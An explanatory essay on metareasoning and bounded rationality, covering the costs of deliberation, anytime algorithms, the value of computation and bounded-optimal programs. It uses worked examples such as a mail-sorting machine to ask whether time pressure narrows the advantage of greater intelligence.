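# Do the costs of deliberation limit how much advantage greater intelligence confers?

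## What are the costs of deliberation, and what does intelligence buy?

Deliberation is the computation an agent performs before acting in order to choose a better action. The agent may be a person, an animal, a chess program or a robot. Longer deliberation generally leads to better choices, but the world usually changes in the meantime. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin et al., 2015) gives the example of an autonomous drone, which remains subject to gravity while its computer plans the next move. The drone must either burn energy to hover or sink and face a different situation from the one in which it began planning.

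Suppose the drone gets a more intelligent planner, which would find a better manoeuvre than the old one if both had unlimited time. How much the new planner helps depends on how far the drone falls before the planner finishes. The general question is whether, and by how much, such costs shrink a more intelligent agent's advantage over a less intelligent one. The answer matters for predictions about machines far more intelligent than people. Some of these predictions assume that such a machine would win nearly any contest, but a contest may end before better reasoning can make a difference.

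### What an agent loses by thinking

Deliberation cost is whatever an agent loses by thinking, which can include its chance to act at all. In another of Lin and colleagues' examples, a space probe approaching a comet can land more safely the longer it plans, until the comet flies out of range. A short essay in the online magazine Edge points out that deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is of little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot that has to classify objects on a conveyor belt, which appear at irregular intervals, before they reach the end. Studying an image for longer makes a correct classification more likely, but a correct answer after the object has gone is no more useful than no answer. When several objects are in view, studying one also leaves less time for the others.

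The situation can also change while the agent deliberates, as it does for the sinking drone, so that the finished plan no longer fits. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* remarks that it may not be much use to spend ten minutes deriving what was the best thing to do ten minutes ago. The harm from such a change depends partly on whether the agent can undo it. Lin and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a windy grid of 100 by 100 cells towards a goal in one corner. Each round of planning carried a fixed penalty of 1 and left the agent drifting in the wind, which blew away from the goal over most of the grid. Planning for one to three rounds at the start and then moving was close to the best possible policy. More elaborate programs, which estimated at every step whether more planning would help, did well in many runs but sometimes planned for too long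 and drifted into regions from which they struggled to return. When the researchers changed the wind's direction along the top edge so that it offered a way back to the goal, the same programs did much better.

Finally, thinking uses up processor time, energy and money, even when nothing in the world is changing. In a 1967 passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the statistician Leonard Savage imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The classical theory of rational choice requires that person to calculate the digit, which would be a waste if calculating it cost more than the prize. In practice, thinking uses up resources while the world changes. A Mars rover that plans as a sandstorm approaches drains its battery while the storm gets closer.

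Time pressure here means that delay lowers the payoff or a deadline cuts deliberation short. Latency is the time between an agent's receiving an observation and producing its response. Deliberation is only one part of the time an agent needs. Dean and Boddy divide their robot's time into predicting an event, deliberating about it and carrying out the reaction. A robot that must reach out and grasp an object has less time left to deliberate than one that only has to press a button, and better reasoning does not make its arm move faster.

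### Simon and Good

The classical theory of rational choice tells an agent to take the action with the highest expected utility, the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and assumes that finding this action takes no time or effort. The American social scientist Herbert Simon objected in "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice" (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 1955), the subject of Giarlotta and Petralia's *Simon's bounded rationality* (2024). He wanted a conception of rational behaviour that fitted the information and computing capacity organisms actually have, and in 1957 he named it "bounded rationality". In chess, one of his examples, a player working out perfect play by the standard game-theoretic procedure would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon proposed satisficing instead, in which the agent goes through its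 options until it finds one that reaches a level it fixed beforehand as good enough.

The British statistician I. J. Good kept the idea that a rational agent maximizes, but changed the quantity it maximizes. In 1952 he had observed that the rules of rational behaviour take time and effort to apply. His letter *46656 Varieties of Bayesians* (1971), a half-joking classification of statisticians, defines "Type II rationality" as the recommendation to "maximize expected utility allowing for the cost of theorizing". Savage suspected, but could not prove, that any theory with such an allowance would run into paradox. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian raise a more practical difficulty, that working out which deliberation is best may itself take an extremely large amount of computation. To address this, they assess whole programs instead of single decisions. They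 call a program bounded-optimal if it does at least as well, in a given environment, as any other program its machine can run.

### How a decision improves with time

To say anything exact about what an agent loses by deliberating, we need to know how good its decision would be if it had to stop at a given moment. In 1988, Dean and Boddy drew attention to algorithms that can be interrupted at any point and still return their best answer so far, and named them anytime algorithms. The answers improve in some regular way with time. A performance profile is the curve that shows how good the decision is after each amount of thinking time.

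The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* graphs a simple example. One line shows the quality of the best action the agent has found so far, valued as if the agent had taken it at time zero, and this rises over time. Another shows a penalty that grows in proportion to the delay. The net value of acting, which is the quality minus the penalty, peaks at about 2.5 units of time. After that, the agent still finds better actions, but the improvements are smaller than the added penalty. If it deliberates beyond 4.3 units, it does worse than if it had acted on its initial guess. In real cases, quality tends to rise in jumps, as the agent finds a new best action, and the penalty usually depends on deadlines that the agent may not know.

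Profiles differ a good deal in shape. Some of those that Dean and Boddy analyse are these:

- a step, where the procedure yields nothing until it has finished and then its whole value at once;
- a straight line up to a ceiling;
- a curve of diminishing returns, on which later seconds add no more than earlier ones.

How much an agent loses when it is interrupted depends on the shape of its profile. An agent with a step-shaped profile gets no benefit from deliberating if the deadline falls just before the step, while an agent with diminishing returns may already have most of the benefit.

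Boddy and Dean (1989), in *Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems*, measured how planning time affected the performance of a simulated robot that delivers parcels around a city. Without a planned route, the robot had to work its way round obstacles as it met them, and took about three times as long to reach an address as it would have over open ground. A fully planned route averaged only 7 percent longer than the direct distance. The time saved rose linearly as the robot planned more of the route, and stopped rising once the route was complete. The robot could also spend time improving the order of its deliveries. Starting from an initial order, which could be random, it rearranged pairs of legs to shorten the tour, which by the end averaged within 2 percent of the shortest possible. Whether planning was worth the wait depended on how much travel time a second of planning saved. When the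 saving was very small, only the last leg was worth planning, and only while the robot was travelling the earlier ones, because planning then caused no delay.

### Three ways of being more intelligent

"More intelligent" can refer to different features of a performance profile, and people who argue about superior intelligence do not always make clear which one they mean.

One agent may make better decisions than another when both have unlimited time, because it can eventually find plans that the other would never find. Alternatively, two agents may eventually make equally good decisions, but one may improve faster. Faster hardware has this effect because it runs the same steps in less time, and so does a method that needs fewer steps. An agent may also have a better first guess before any deliberation. An experienced chess player sees a decent move at a glance, while a novice has to search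 for one.

A good first guess often comes from advance computation, which is thinking done before the moment of action and stored as rules, plans or a trained policy (a rule that assigns an action to each situation). The agent does this thinking when nothing is pressing, but there are limits to how much it can work out in advance. Some planning methods try to find an action for every possible state before the agent acts, but Lin and colleagues point out that their rover in the sandstorm faces a range of situations too large and uncertain for a complete plan, so it has to do some of its thinking on the spot.

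A person who reasons well usually also reasons fast and has good instincts. But someone can have one of these three advantages without the others, and time pressure affects each differently.

### A weak thesis and a strong one

The claim that deliberation costs limit intelligence has a weak form and a strong form. The weak thesis is that deliberation costs cap what any agent can achieve, so an agent does no better than it would if thinking were free, and usually does worse. Russell and Subramanian define a perfectly rational agent as one that acts at every instant to maximize its expected utility, given what it has learned. Choosing an action takes computation, and computation takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. They add that a chess program may be certain to find the right move eventually and still take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. The argument applies to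 agents of any intelligence, from a novice chess player to a machine far beyond human ability.

On the strong thesis, deliberation costs narrow the gap between a more and a less intelligent agent. This thesis, unlike the weak one, would bear on how dangerous or dominant a very intelligent machine could be. It does not follow from the weak thesis, because costs can cap each agent's performance without narrowing the gap between them. The invented figures below illustrate this. They rate the quality of two agents' decisions out of 100, first with unlimited time and then when both must act after one second.

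| Where the stronger agent is better | Unlimited time (stronger, weaker) | After one second (stronger, weaker) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions given unlimited time | 90, 70 | 40, 40 | falls from 20 to 0 |
| Speed of improvement | 90, 90 | 80, 50 | grows from 0 to 30 |
| First guess | 90, 90 | 60, 40 | grows from 0 to 20 |

The weak thesis holds in every row, since both agents do worse with one second than with unlimited time. The strong thesis holds only in the top row, where the stronger agent's advantage comes from plans that neither agent has time to reach. If the advantage comes from speed or a good first guess, a deadline makes it apparent.

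The table also assumes that both agents face the same deadline and start thinking at the same time. This is roughly true in a game with equal clocks. In many other contests, the stronger side thinks faster or has done its thinking beforehand, so a delay that would ruin its opponent does it little harm. Whether thinking sets both sides back equally therefore matters as much as how far it sets them back.

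### Measuring the advantage

Returns to intelligence are how much an agent's results improve when its intelligence rises by a given amount. Results depend on the task as well as the quality of the agent's decisions. In a race for a single prize, a slightly better decision may win the whole prize, but in a task with little room for improvement, such as noughts and crosses, even a vastly better player can do no better than draw against a competent one.

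Chess has the most familiar measure of such differences. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, set so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half. The usual formula gives the stronger player an expected share of

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

of the points, where *d* is the rating lead. A lead of 100 points predicts about 64 percent, 200 points about 76 percent and 400 points about 91 percent. Because the rating measures players only against each other, it bears directly on the strong thesis. If a shorter clock makes both players blunder more often and the stronger one still scores 64 percent, then time pressure has lowered the standard of play and left the gap where it was.

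The largest claims about intelligence concern superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough for one agent to achieve complete world domination. People disagree about whether a superintelligent agent would have such a lead. A high rating in any one game would not settle the question, because domination would require success in many kinds of contest, including some that last seconds and some against opponents who have prepared for years.

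## When is more thinking worth its cost?

Whether to act now or think longer is itself a decision, so decision theory applies to it. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), Matheson made this point in 1968, drawing on a theory that values information by how much it improves a decision. In the same year, I. J. Good independently proposed using the idea to control a chess program's search. From the late 1980s, Eric Horvitz, and separately Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, developed it into a theory of metareasoning, which is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop.

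### The value of a computation

The value of computation is the expected improvement in the decision from a further computation, minus the cost of that computation. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, set out the version that Russell and Wefald published in 1991. In slightly simplified notation, the net value of a computation S is

V(S) = [U(α<sub>S</sub>) − U(α)] − TC(|S|)

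Here α is the default action, which the agent would take if it stopped thinking now, and α<sub>S</sub> is the action it would take after performing S. U is the value of an action if the agent takes it immediately, so the term in square brackets is the benefit of switching from α to α<sub>S</sub>. |S| is how long S takes, and TC, the time cost, is what the agent loses by waiting that long. In Schut and Wooldridge's example, a chief executive could cut spending now or first spend a week running a simulation of the business. If the simulation leads the executive to close factories instead, its benefit is the difference in value between the two policies, and its time cost is whatever the firm loses during the week.

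The executive cannot know the result beforehand, or there would be no reason to run the simulation, so the agent has to average over the results that S might produce. Russell and Wefald's rule is to perform the computation with the highest expected net value, reassess, and repeat until no computation has a positive expected net value, then act.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, describe a robot whose expected values are easy to calculate. It can dig at one of three sites or not dig at all. Site A has a 1/8 chance of gold, worth 5; site B has a 1/2 chance of silver, worth 3; and site C has a 1/2 chance of copper, worth 2. Finding nothing is worth 0, and not digging is worth 1 because it saves the cost of digging. With no further information, the robot should dig for silver, which has an expected value of 1.5.

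The robot can also test a site before it digs. The mathematics is the same as for a computation, although a test gathers information from outside and a computation works on what the agent already has. The test at B is always right. Half the time it finds silver and the robot gets 3. Otherwise the robot takes an option worth 1. The average is 2, an improvement of 0.5 over deciding without the test, so the robot should run the test if the delay would reduce the payoff by less than 0.5.

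Suppose the test finds silver at B. A test for copper now has no value, since the robot will dig at B whatever the result, even though it might well learn something from the test. In the formula, α<sub>S</sub> is the same action as α for every possible result, so the bracket is zero and only the cost term remains. A test for gold still has a little value, because a positive result would raise the expected value of site A to 3⅓. If there is no silver at B, the copper test becomes the best one to run. The silver test takes three units of time and the other tests take two each. With five units available, the best plan is to test for silver first, then for gold if there is silver and for copper if there is not.

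A program that searches through possible moves in a game can waste much of its effort on positions that have no bearing on its choice. Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives the expected benefit of examining a rival to the current best move as

∫<sub>m</sub><sup>∞</sup> p(x)(x − m) dx

where m is the value of the current best move and p(x) is the probability density of the rival's new estimated value, x. Only values above m count, so the integral is zero if the rival has no chance of overtaking. A computation about the current best move matters in the opposite case, when it might bring that move's value below the runner-up's.

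Russell tried the method in the board game Othello. His program skipped positions that could not affect its choice and examined those with the highest expected benefit first. Its opponent was a standard alpha-beta search, which follows all lines of play to a fixed depth except those it can prove irrelevant. Both programs used the same function to evaluate positions. Against a search to depth six, Russell's program won six games to two and examined about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games are a small sample, and the position counts leave out the time the program spent estimating what each computation was worth. Still, the sixtyfold difference suggests that much of the standard search had no effect on the moves.

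The formula assigns the same time cost whichever action the agent takes, and Schut and Wooldridge note that this requires the best action to stay the same while the agent thinks. That may be roughly true of the executive's week, but it is false of the drone that sinks while it plans. Lin and colleagues therefore combine benefit and cost in a single measure. They define the value of computation as the expected long-run result of thinking for one more step, including whatever happens to the agent in the meantime, minus the expected long-run result of acting now.

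### When to stop

Some reasoning produces nothing useful until it has finished. Schut and Wooldridge mention MYCIN, an early computer system that advised on infectious diseases. If it takes 48 hours to establish whether a specimen is infected, MYCIN cannot reach a decision sooner, although a physician often has to act on early signs of bacterial growth. An anytime algorithm, which always has an answer ready, lets the agent choose when to stop. Dean and Boddy also wanted the agent to be able to suspend such an algorithm and resume it later with almost no overhead, so that the agent could move between problems. When every problem shows diminishing returns, the agent can simply give each slice of time to the pending problem that gains most from it.

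For a single problem, the agent should stop when the marginal gain from thinking equals the marginal cost. According to Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, there is only one such point when the marginal gain keeps shrinking and the marginal cost does not fall. Otherwise the net value of thinking may have several peaks, and an agent that stops at the first may miss a higher one.

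The following illustration uses Horvitz and Breese's simplest model with invented figures. After *t* minutes of thought, the quality of an agent's decision is

100(1 − e<sup>−kt</sup>)

so it starts at 0 and climbs towards 100, quickly at first and then more slowly. The constant *k* sets the speed of improvement. Each minute costs *c* points, so the agent nets 100(1 − e<sup>−kt</sup>) − *ct*. The marginal gain is 100*k*e<sup>−kt</sup> points a minute, and setting this equal to *c* gives the best stopping time:

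t* = ln(100k/c) / k

With *k* = 1, the results for four different costs are these:

| Cost per minute (*c*) | Best stopping time | Quality of decision | Points spent on thinking | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 minutes | 99 | 4.6 | 94.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 minutes | 90 | 23.0 | 67.0 |
| 50 | 0.7 minutes | 50 | 34.7 | 15.3 |
| 100 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each minute of thought subtracts 100 points, even the first moment isn't worthwhile, and the agent should act on its first guess. If each minute subtracts 10, the agent should stop when its decision is still 10 points short of perfect. The timing doesn't have to be exact, because the net value changes slowly near its peak. Stopping after two minutes nets 66.5 points, and stopping after three nets 65. But an agent that thinks for ten minutes loses 100 points to reach a nearly perfect decision, so it nets almost nothing.

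In Horvitz and Breese's example, urgency sharply reduces the value of thinking. On a scale where a perfect answer is worth 1, they set *k*, the rate at which thinking closes the gap to a perfect answer, at 0.1 per second and the penalty for delay at 0.04 per second. The best time to stop was 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. Doubling the penalty cut the best time to 2.23 seconds and the net value by more than nine-tenths, to 0.02.

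Urgency can also change which method of reasoning is best, as Horvitz (1987) illustrates in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*. In his example, an automated system in an intensive-care unit must estimate the probability that a patient with breathing trouble has a certain condition before deciding on a costly treatment. It could run random simulations, which keep improving the estimate for a long time. It could use a simplified model of the disease, which gives a better estimate early on but improves more slowly later. Or it could apply a stored default rule, which takes almost no time and never improves. The simulations are best while the patient can wait. If the patient suddenly shows signs of poor oxygenation, the simplified model becomes better, and if blood pressure collapses, the stored rule may be best. Horvitz's comparison is an illustration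 and is not based on measurements. It shows why computation done in advance, such as the expert knowledge in a default rule, can be most valuable when there is no time to do more.

### The cost of choosing what to compute

In the illustration, the agent knows exactly how much another minute will add. A real agent has to estimate this for every computation it might perform. These estimates are harder than the formula suggests because a computation's value depends on what the agent computes next, so a full calculation would have to consider every sequence of computations that might follow.

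Most practical methods avoid this with a myopic approximation, which values each computation as if the agent had to act immediately after it. The approximation gives the right answer when each computation adds less than the one before. It can fail badly when two computations would change the decision only if done together.

A model analysed by Hay and colleagues can be used to show that an agent may think too little if it looks only one step ahead. The agent chooses between an action that succeeds 70 percent of the time and another whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. It can simulate the unknown action before it chooses, but each simulation carries a fixed penalty, measured in percentage points of success. One successful simulation would raise its estimate of the unknown rate from 50 to 67 percent, which is still too low to change its choice. A myopic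 agent, which considers only the next simulation, therefore expects no benefit and never starts, even if the penalty is close to zero. But two successes in a row, which have a probability of 1/3, would raise the estimate to 75 percent, 5 points above the known action. An agent that looks two steps ahead therefore expects to gain 1.7 points on average, before penalties. It needs 1.5 simulations on average, because it stops if the first one fails, so simulating is worthwhile if the penalty is below about 1.1 points per simulation.

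Hay and colleagues prove that in problems of this type, where each computation has a fixed cost and nothing else changes, the myopic rule errs only by stopping too soon. This guarantee doesn't extend to agents in a changing world. Lin and colleagues' programs, which also relied on a one-step assumption, sometimes planned for too long in the wind.

Even so, the approximation can work well. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) call their version "untenable in general" but report that an Othello program built on it soundly beat an alpha-beta search while examining far fewer positions.

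Even an optimal policy can, with bad luck, spend more on a decision than the decision was worth. Hay and colleagues show that the average number of computations it performs cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If knowing everything relevant would improve a decision by 20 points, and each computation costs 2, the policy averages at most ten computations. In a single case it may perform many more. Suppose an action succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, and the agent's simulations of it produce equal numbers of successes and failures. The agent is then exactly as uncertain as when it began. It cannot recover what it has spent, so if a simulation was worth its cost at the start, another is worth it now, however many the agent has already run.

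Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation, so the agent could ask whether the estimate is worth making, and then whether that question is worth asking. Horvitz pointed out in 1987 that designers would have to use experiments or rules of thumb to limit the effort spent on metareasoning and avoid an infinite regress. The regress causes little difficulty in Horvitz and Breese's model because a formula gives the best stopping time, and they add the time needed to apply it, a hundredth of a second in their example, to the total. It becomes a problem when an agent has no formula that is quick to apply and still insists on the best possible decision at every level.

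### How hard the choice can be

Conitzer and Sandholm showed that metareasoning can be very hard even in simple cases. Their results use two standard classes of difficult problems, NP-hard and PSPACE-hard. A fast general method for any NP-hard problem would also solve a large family of difficult problems in scheduling, packing and logic, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as difficult as anything a computer can solve with moderate memory and unlimited time.

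The first of Conitzer and Sandholm's problems concerns a newspaper company with delivery trucks in three cities. Orders arrive by midnight, and the company has until 5 a.m. to improve the trucks' routes with an anytime algorithm. It knows in advance how much it would save in each city for any amount of computing time. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5, for instance by giving three hours to the first city and two to the second. With six hours, it should instead spend all the time on the third city, which saves 4. Because one extra hour can change the whole allocation, the company cannot build up the best plan an hour at a time. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and a proposed solution is easy to check.

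Their second problem generalizes the digging robot's. An agent has limited time to evaluate several actions before picking one. The problem is NP-hard even if the agent can take only one evaluation step per action and every outcome is worth −1, 0 or 1. In the third, the agent chooses a limited number of tests or computations to find out which state the world is in. This problem is NP-hard under a natural restriction and PSPACE-hard in general.

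These results concern the worst case and perfect solutions, so they do not rule out a fast method that usually gets close to the best choice. Conitzer and Sandholm also note that the trucks problem becomes easy if every city shows diminishing returns from the first minute, which is the case Dean and Boddy had solved. They doubt this is typical, since many algorithms need a set-up phase with no improvement, and some improve again after they switch to a new technique.

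A theorem by Lin and colleagues sounds more encouraging. They showed that metareasoning is at most polynomially harder than planning that ignores the cost of thinking. Roughly, if the planner needs *n* steps to finish, finding the best way to alternate between planning and acting takes at most some fixed power of *n* steps, such as *n*² or *n*³. In the proof, they run the planner to the end and record every state it passes through. They then build and solve a larger decision problem in which each situation combines a state of the world with a state of the planner.

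The theorem is consistent with the hardness results because it compares metareasoning with the underlying planning problem, which may itself take impossibly long to solve. Lin and colleagues' agent also has fewer options, since it has one planner and decides only whether to run it further or act on its current recommendation. They still regard optimal metareasoning as impractical. It takes appreciably more computation than the planning alone, so the agent has to divide its time between the two, which brings back the regress. The method in the proof may also solve the whole planning problem to decide whether planning is worthwhile, and it assumes that the agent knows in advance how the planner will progress, which a real agent does not.

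### Learning which computations to perform

An agent can avoid much of this work by learning from experience which computations tend to be worthwhile. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) note that, as long as further computation keeps improving the decision, the benefit of computing is at least that of one computation followed by action and at most that of perfect information. Both limits are fairly easy to calculate. Their program estimates the value of a computation as a weighted mixture of such quantities, minus a weighted cost. It learns the weights by trying different settings and keeping those that earn the most reward.

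In one test of the learned policy, an agent predicts one of two outcomes, gaining 1 point if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. Before answering, it can observe up to 29 pieces of evidence, each at a cost. The learned policy scored at most 5.19 percent below the optimal one at every cost tested. It beat the myopic rule, which looks only one step ahead, by an average of 20.3 percent over the range of costs at which the optimal policy made more than one observation. The myopic rule did relatively well at high costs, because looking further ahead doesn't help when only one observation is worth making.

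Metareasoning still takes computation here. Before the test, the program tried 500 settings of its weights on 2,500 practice rounds each, or 1.25 million rounds in total. This practice helps it decide when to think only if later problems resemble the practice ones. Callaway and colleagues also tried the method on a more realistic problem, in which an emergency manager has to choose which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives and can run slow simulations of the damage first. The method was still useful there after they counted the time spent on metareasoning.

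Software that chooses machine-learning methods for its users has the same problem, because testing each candidate method on the data is slow. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021) describe some solutions in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*. The tool auto-sklearn starts with candidates that did well on earlier data sets, while ML-Plan works out when to stop looking for new candidates and re-examine the best ones it has. Their impression is that no existing tool does this in a provably optimal way.

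### Intelligence and knowing when to stop

If intelligence includes the ability to choose computations well, a more intelligent agent will tend to stop at a better time. Callaway and colleagues call the efficient use of limited computation the essence of intelligence. They cite the match in which the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions a second, and they put Kasparov's rate at about three. But Kasparov may have needed so few because he could judge a position well at a glance, rather than because he chose better which positions to examine. Russell's Othello games are clearer evidence, since the two programs judged positions in the same way and differed in which ones they examined.

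An agent can be good at a task and still misjudge when to stop thinking. In the illustration above, the best stopping time depends on the agent's speed as well as the penalty for delay. If each minute of thinking loses 10 points, an agent with *k* = 0.1 should not think at all, one with *k* = 0.27 should think for 3.7 minutes, and one with *k* = 10 should stop after 28 seconds. Suppose an agent's speed rises from *k* = 1 to *k* = 10, but it keeps thinking for 2.3 minutes out of habit. Its net value rises from 67 to 77, when it could have reached 94. The extra speed still helps, but the agent misses more than half of the possible improvement because it has not learned how fast it now is.

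A more capable agent may also have more methods to choose from, which makes the choice harder, but it may be better at predicting its own progress and judging how much time it has before it must act. The theory cannot settle which effect is larger, because it takes the performance profile and the cost of delay as given and derives what the agent should do. It also treats the cost of delay as a fact about the agent's surroundings, although in a contest that cost depends partly on what an opponent does with the same time.

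## What is the best a limited machine can do?

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress of metareasoning by applying bounded optimality to whole programs, which they judge by their results over everything that happens to the agent.

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) describes a game in which a player sees a random number about 100 binary digits long and may say whether it is prime. A right answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1,000, and declining to answer earns 1. The running time for a test deducts 2 points, so a player who tests the number and answers correctly ends up with 0. For any particular number, some program earns the full 2 points without a test by printing the right answer, but nobody knows which program that is until someone has tested the number. Across all the numbers a player might see, the best program always declines and earns 1 point.

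### Choosing a program instead of an action

An agent function is a complete description of how an agent behaves. For every possible history of observations, it gives the action that the agent takes at that instant, which may be no action at all. In Russell and Subramanian's definition, a perfectly rational agent has the best agent function of all:

f<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>f</sub> V(f, E)

Here E is the environment, or a range of environments with a probability for each. V is the expected utility of behaving in a certain way there, and "argmax" picks out the function with the highest value. The formula makes no mention of a computer. A real agent consists of a machine, M, running some program, l, from the set L<sub>M</sub> of all programs that M can run. The bounded-optimal program is

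l<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>l ∈ L<sub>M</sub></sub> V(l, M, E)

In words, it is the program that gets the best results on average when this machine runs it in this environment. The formula needs no separate term for the cost of deliberation, because V already includes the consequences of the agent doing nothing, or continuing what it was doing before, while the program computes.

A chess program that searched every line of play to the end of the game would lose on time under tournament rules. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2<sup>2<sup>26</sup></sup> different programs, and only a small fraction of them play legal chess. Because the number is finite, at least one program must have the best expected score against a given group of grandmasters under tournament conditions, though nobody knows which.

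Optimal metareasoning is a different standard which, as Hüllermeier and colleagues explain, takes a particular method of reasoning as given and looks for the best way to control it. It does not count the effort of working out that control. Bounded optimality counts the time a program spends deciding what to compute, so metareasoning helps only if the improvement outweighs the delay. The best program may do no metareasoning and instead follow a fixed routine that its designers worked out beforehand.

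### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian apply the definition to a machine that sorts letters. It scans each letter's postcode and sends the letter to a bin. If it is still processing one letter when the next arrives, it could jam, so a signal marks each arrival and the machine immediately acts on its best answer so far.

The machine has several procedures for reading a postcode, and a program is a list of procedures to run in order. The figures here come from a small example in the paper, except that the quickest procedure has been made slightly more accurate. The quick procedure takes 2 seconds and finds the right bin with probability 0.3, the medium one takes 5 seconds and does so with probability 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and does so with probability 0.7. A letter scores 1 if it is sorted correctly, and 0 if it goes in the wrong bin or no procedure has finished reading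 it.

| When the next letter arrives | Best program | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| After exactly 4 seconds | Quick | 0.30 |
| After exactly 6 seconds | Medium | 0.50 |
| After exactly 8 seconds | Slow | 0.70 |
| At any time within 10 seconds, all equally likely | Quick, then medium | 0.30 |

When the deadline is known, the best program is the most accurate procedure that finishes in time, and running a quicker one first adds nothing. When the deadline is uncertain, running a quick procedure first can give the machine an answer if the next letter comes early. There is a 20 percent chance that the letter comes before the quick procedure finishes, and the machine scores nothing. There is a 50 percent chance that it comes between 2 and 7 seconds, when the machine has only the quick answer, which scores 0.3, and a 30 percent chance that it comes later, when the medium answer is ready and scores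 0.5. The expected score is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the medium procedure alone and 0.21 for the slow one. However, running the quick procedure first delays the medium one by two seconds. With the paper's original figure of 0.2 for the quick procedure, the sequence only ties with the medium procedure alone.

The best program changes again if there is no deadline and each second of delay lowers the score by a fixed amount, as when a taxi is waiting. The machine then runs its whole list before it acts, so the list should have only one procedure. At a loss of 0.05 per second, the slow procedure is best, with a net score of 0.35. At 0.1 per second, only the quick one gains more than it loses. The medium procedure is not the best choice at any rate of loss, although it belongs in the best program when the deadline is uncertain.

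Russell and Subramanian also simulated a sorter with 40 neural networks, which took from 1 to 40 seconds to read a postcode. They assumed that accuracy rose steeply at first, from 59 percent for the one-second network to 99 percent for the five-second one. At about six letters a minute, the most productive rate, the best sequence of networks did about 7 percent better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its performance also hardly changed when letters arrived more irregularly. Rules of thumb for choosing a single network worked only at some arrival rates. A network slow enough to miss one letter in ten did badly when letters came every three seconds or less on average, but it matched the best single network at slower rates. A network that missed half the letters did well at the fastest rates but fell far behind when letters came more than five seconds apart. The sizes of these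 effects depend on the assumed accuracy curve.

### What a stronger machine gains

Suppose one machine can run every program that another can, just as fast, and some further programs. In the same environment, the stronger machine's best achievable score is at least as high, because it can also run the weaker machine's best program.

The argument assumes that the extra capacity has no drawbacks. A drone with a bigger computer may be heavier and drain its battery sooner, and then the old programs will no longer get the same results. The argument also assumes that the stronger machine runs the old programs at their old speed. The next table returns to the sorter whose letters arrive at any time within ten seconds. Two of the machines also have a thorough procedure, which takes 12 seconds at normal speed and finds the right bin with probability 0.95.

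| Machine | Best program | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Quick, then medium | 0.30 |
| Original speed, with the thorough procedure | Quick, then medium | 0.30 |
| Twice as fast | Quick, then slow | 0.49 |
| Half as fast, with the thorough procedure | Quick | 0.18 |

The thorough procedure never finishes in time here, so it leaves the best score unchanged. If the sorter always had 15 seconds per letter, the procedure would raise the best score from 0.70 to 0.95.

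A badly chosen program can still waste the stronger machine's advantage. If the designers make the sorter run the thorough procedure to the end every time, the next letter always arrives before it finishes, and the sorter scores nothing.

A faster machine also needs the right program to get the full benefit of its speed. If the designers double the sorter's speed but keep the old list, quick and then medium, the score rises from 0.30 to 0.40, which is half the possible gain. They get the other half by replacing the medium procedure with the slow one, which now has a fair chance of finishing. The machine in the last row has the most accurate procedure but the lowest score, because it is slow.

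Deliberation costs therefore penalize slower machines and badly managed intelligence. They can also eliminate a stronger machine's advantage, as in the second row, so the strong thesis may be true of a particular task. But they cannot make a well-designed agent worse off for having extra ability, as long as the environment stays the same and the old programs run as fast as before.

### Constant factors in speed

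Small details of the hardware can change which program is strictly the best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, based on the way computer scientists compare algorithms. An algorithm that takes three times as long as another on every input counts as equally good, and one counts as worse only if its running time grows faster as the inputs get larger. In the same spirit, a program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if some fixed increase in the machine's speed would make it as good as any program on the original machine, at least in sufficiently complex environments. Formally, there must be numbers k and n<sub>0</sub> such that, for every rival program l′ and every complexity n above n<sub>0</sub>,

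V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E)

where kM is the same machine running k times as fast, and V* is the program's worst result in any environment of complexity n.

With this standard, designers can build a good program before they know how urgent the task will be. They take the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, and run them one after another. In the mail-sorting model, whatever the pattern of deadlines, a machine four times as fast running this universal program does at least as well as the original machine running the best program for that pattern, provided that something signals when to stop. For example, if the deadline is 5 seconds, the universal program can match the best program for that deadline once it has finished its 8-second stage. The stages up to that point take at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds on the original machine, and less than 4 seconds on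 the faster one. The factor is four because rounding the deadline up to the next stage at most doubles the time, and running the earlier stages at most doubles it again.

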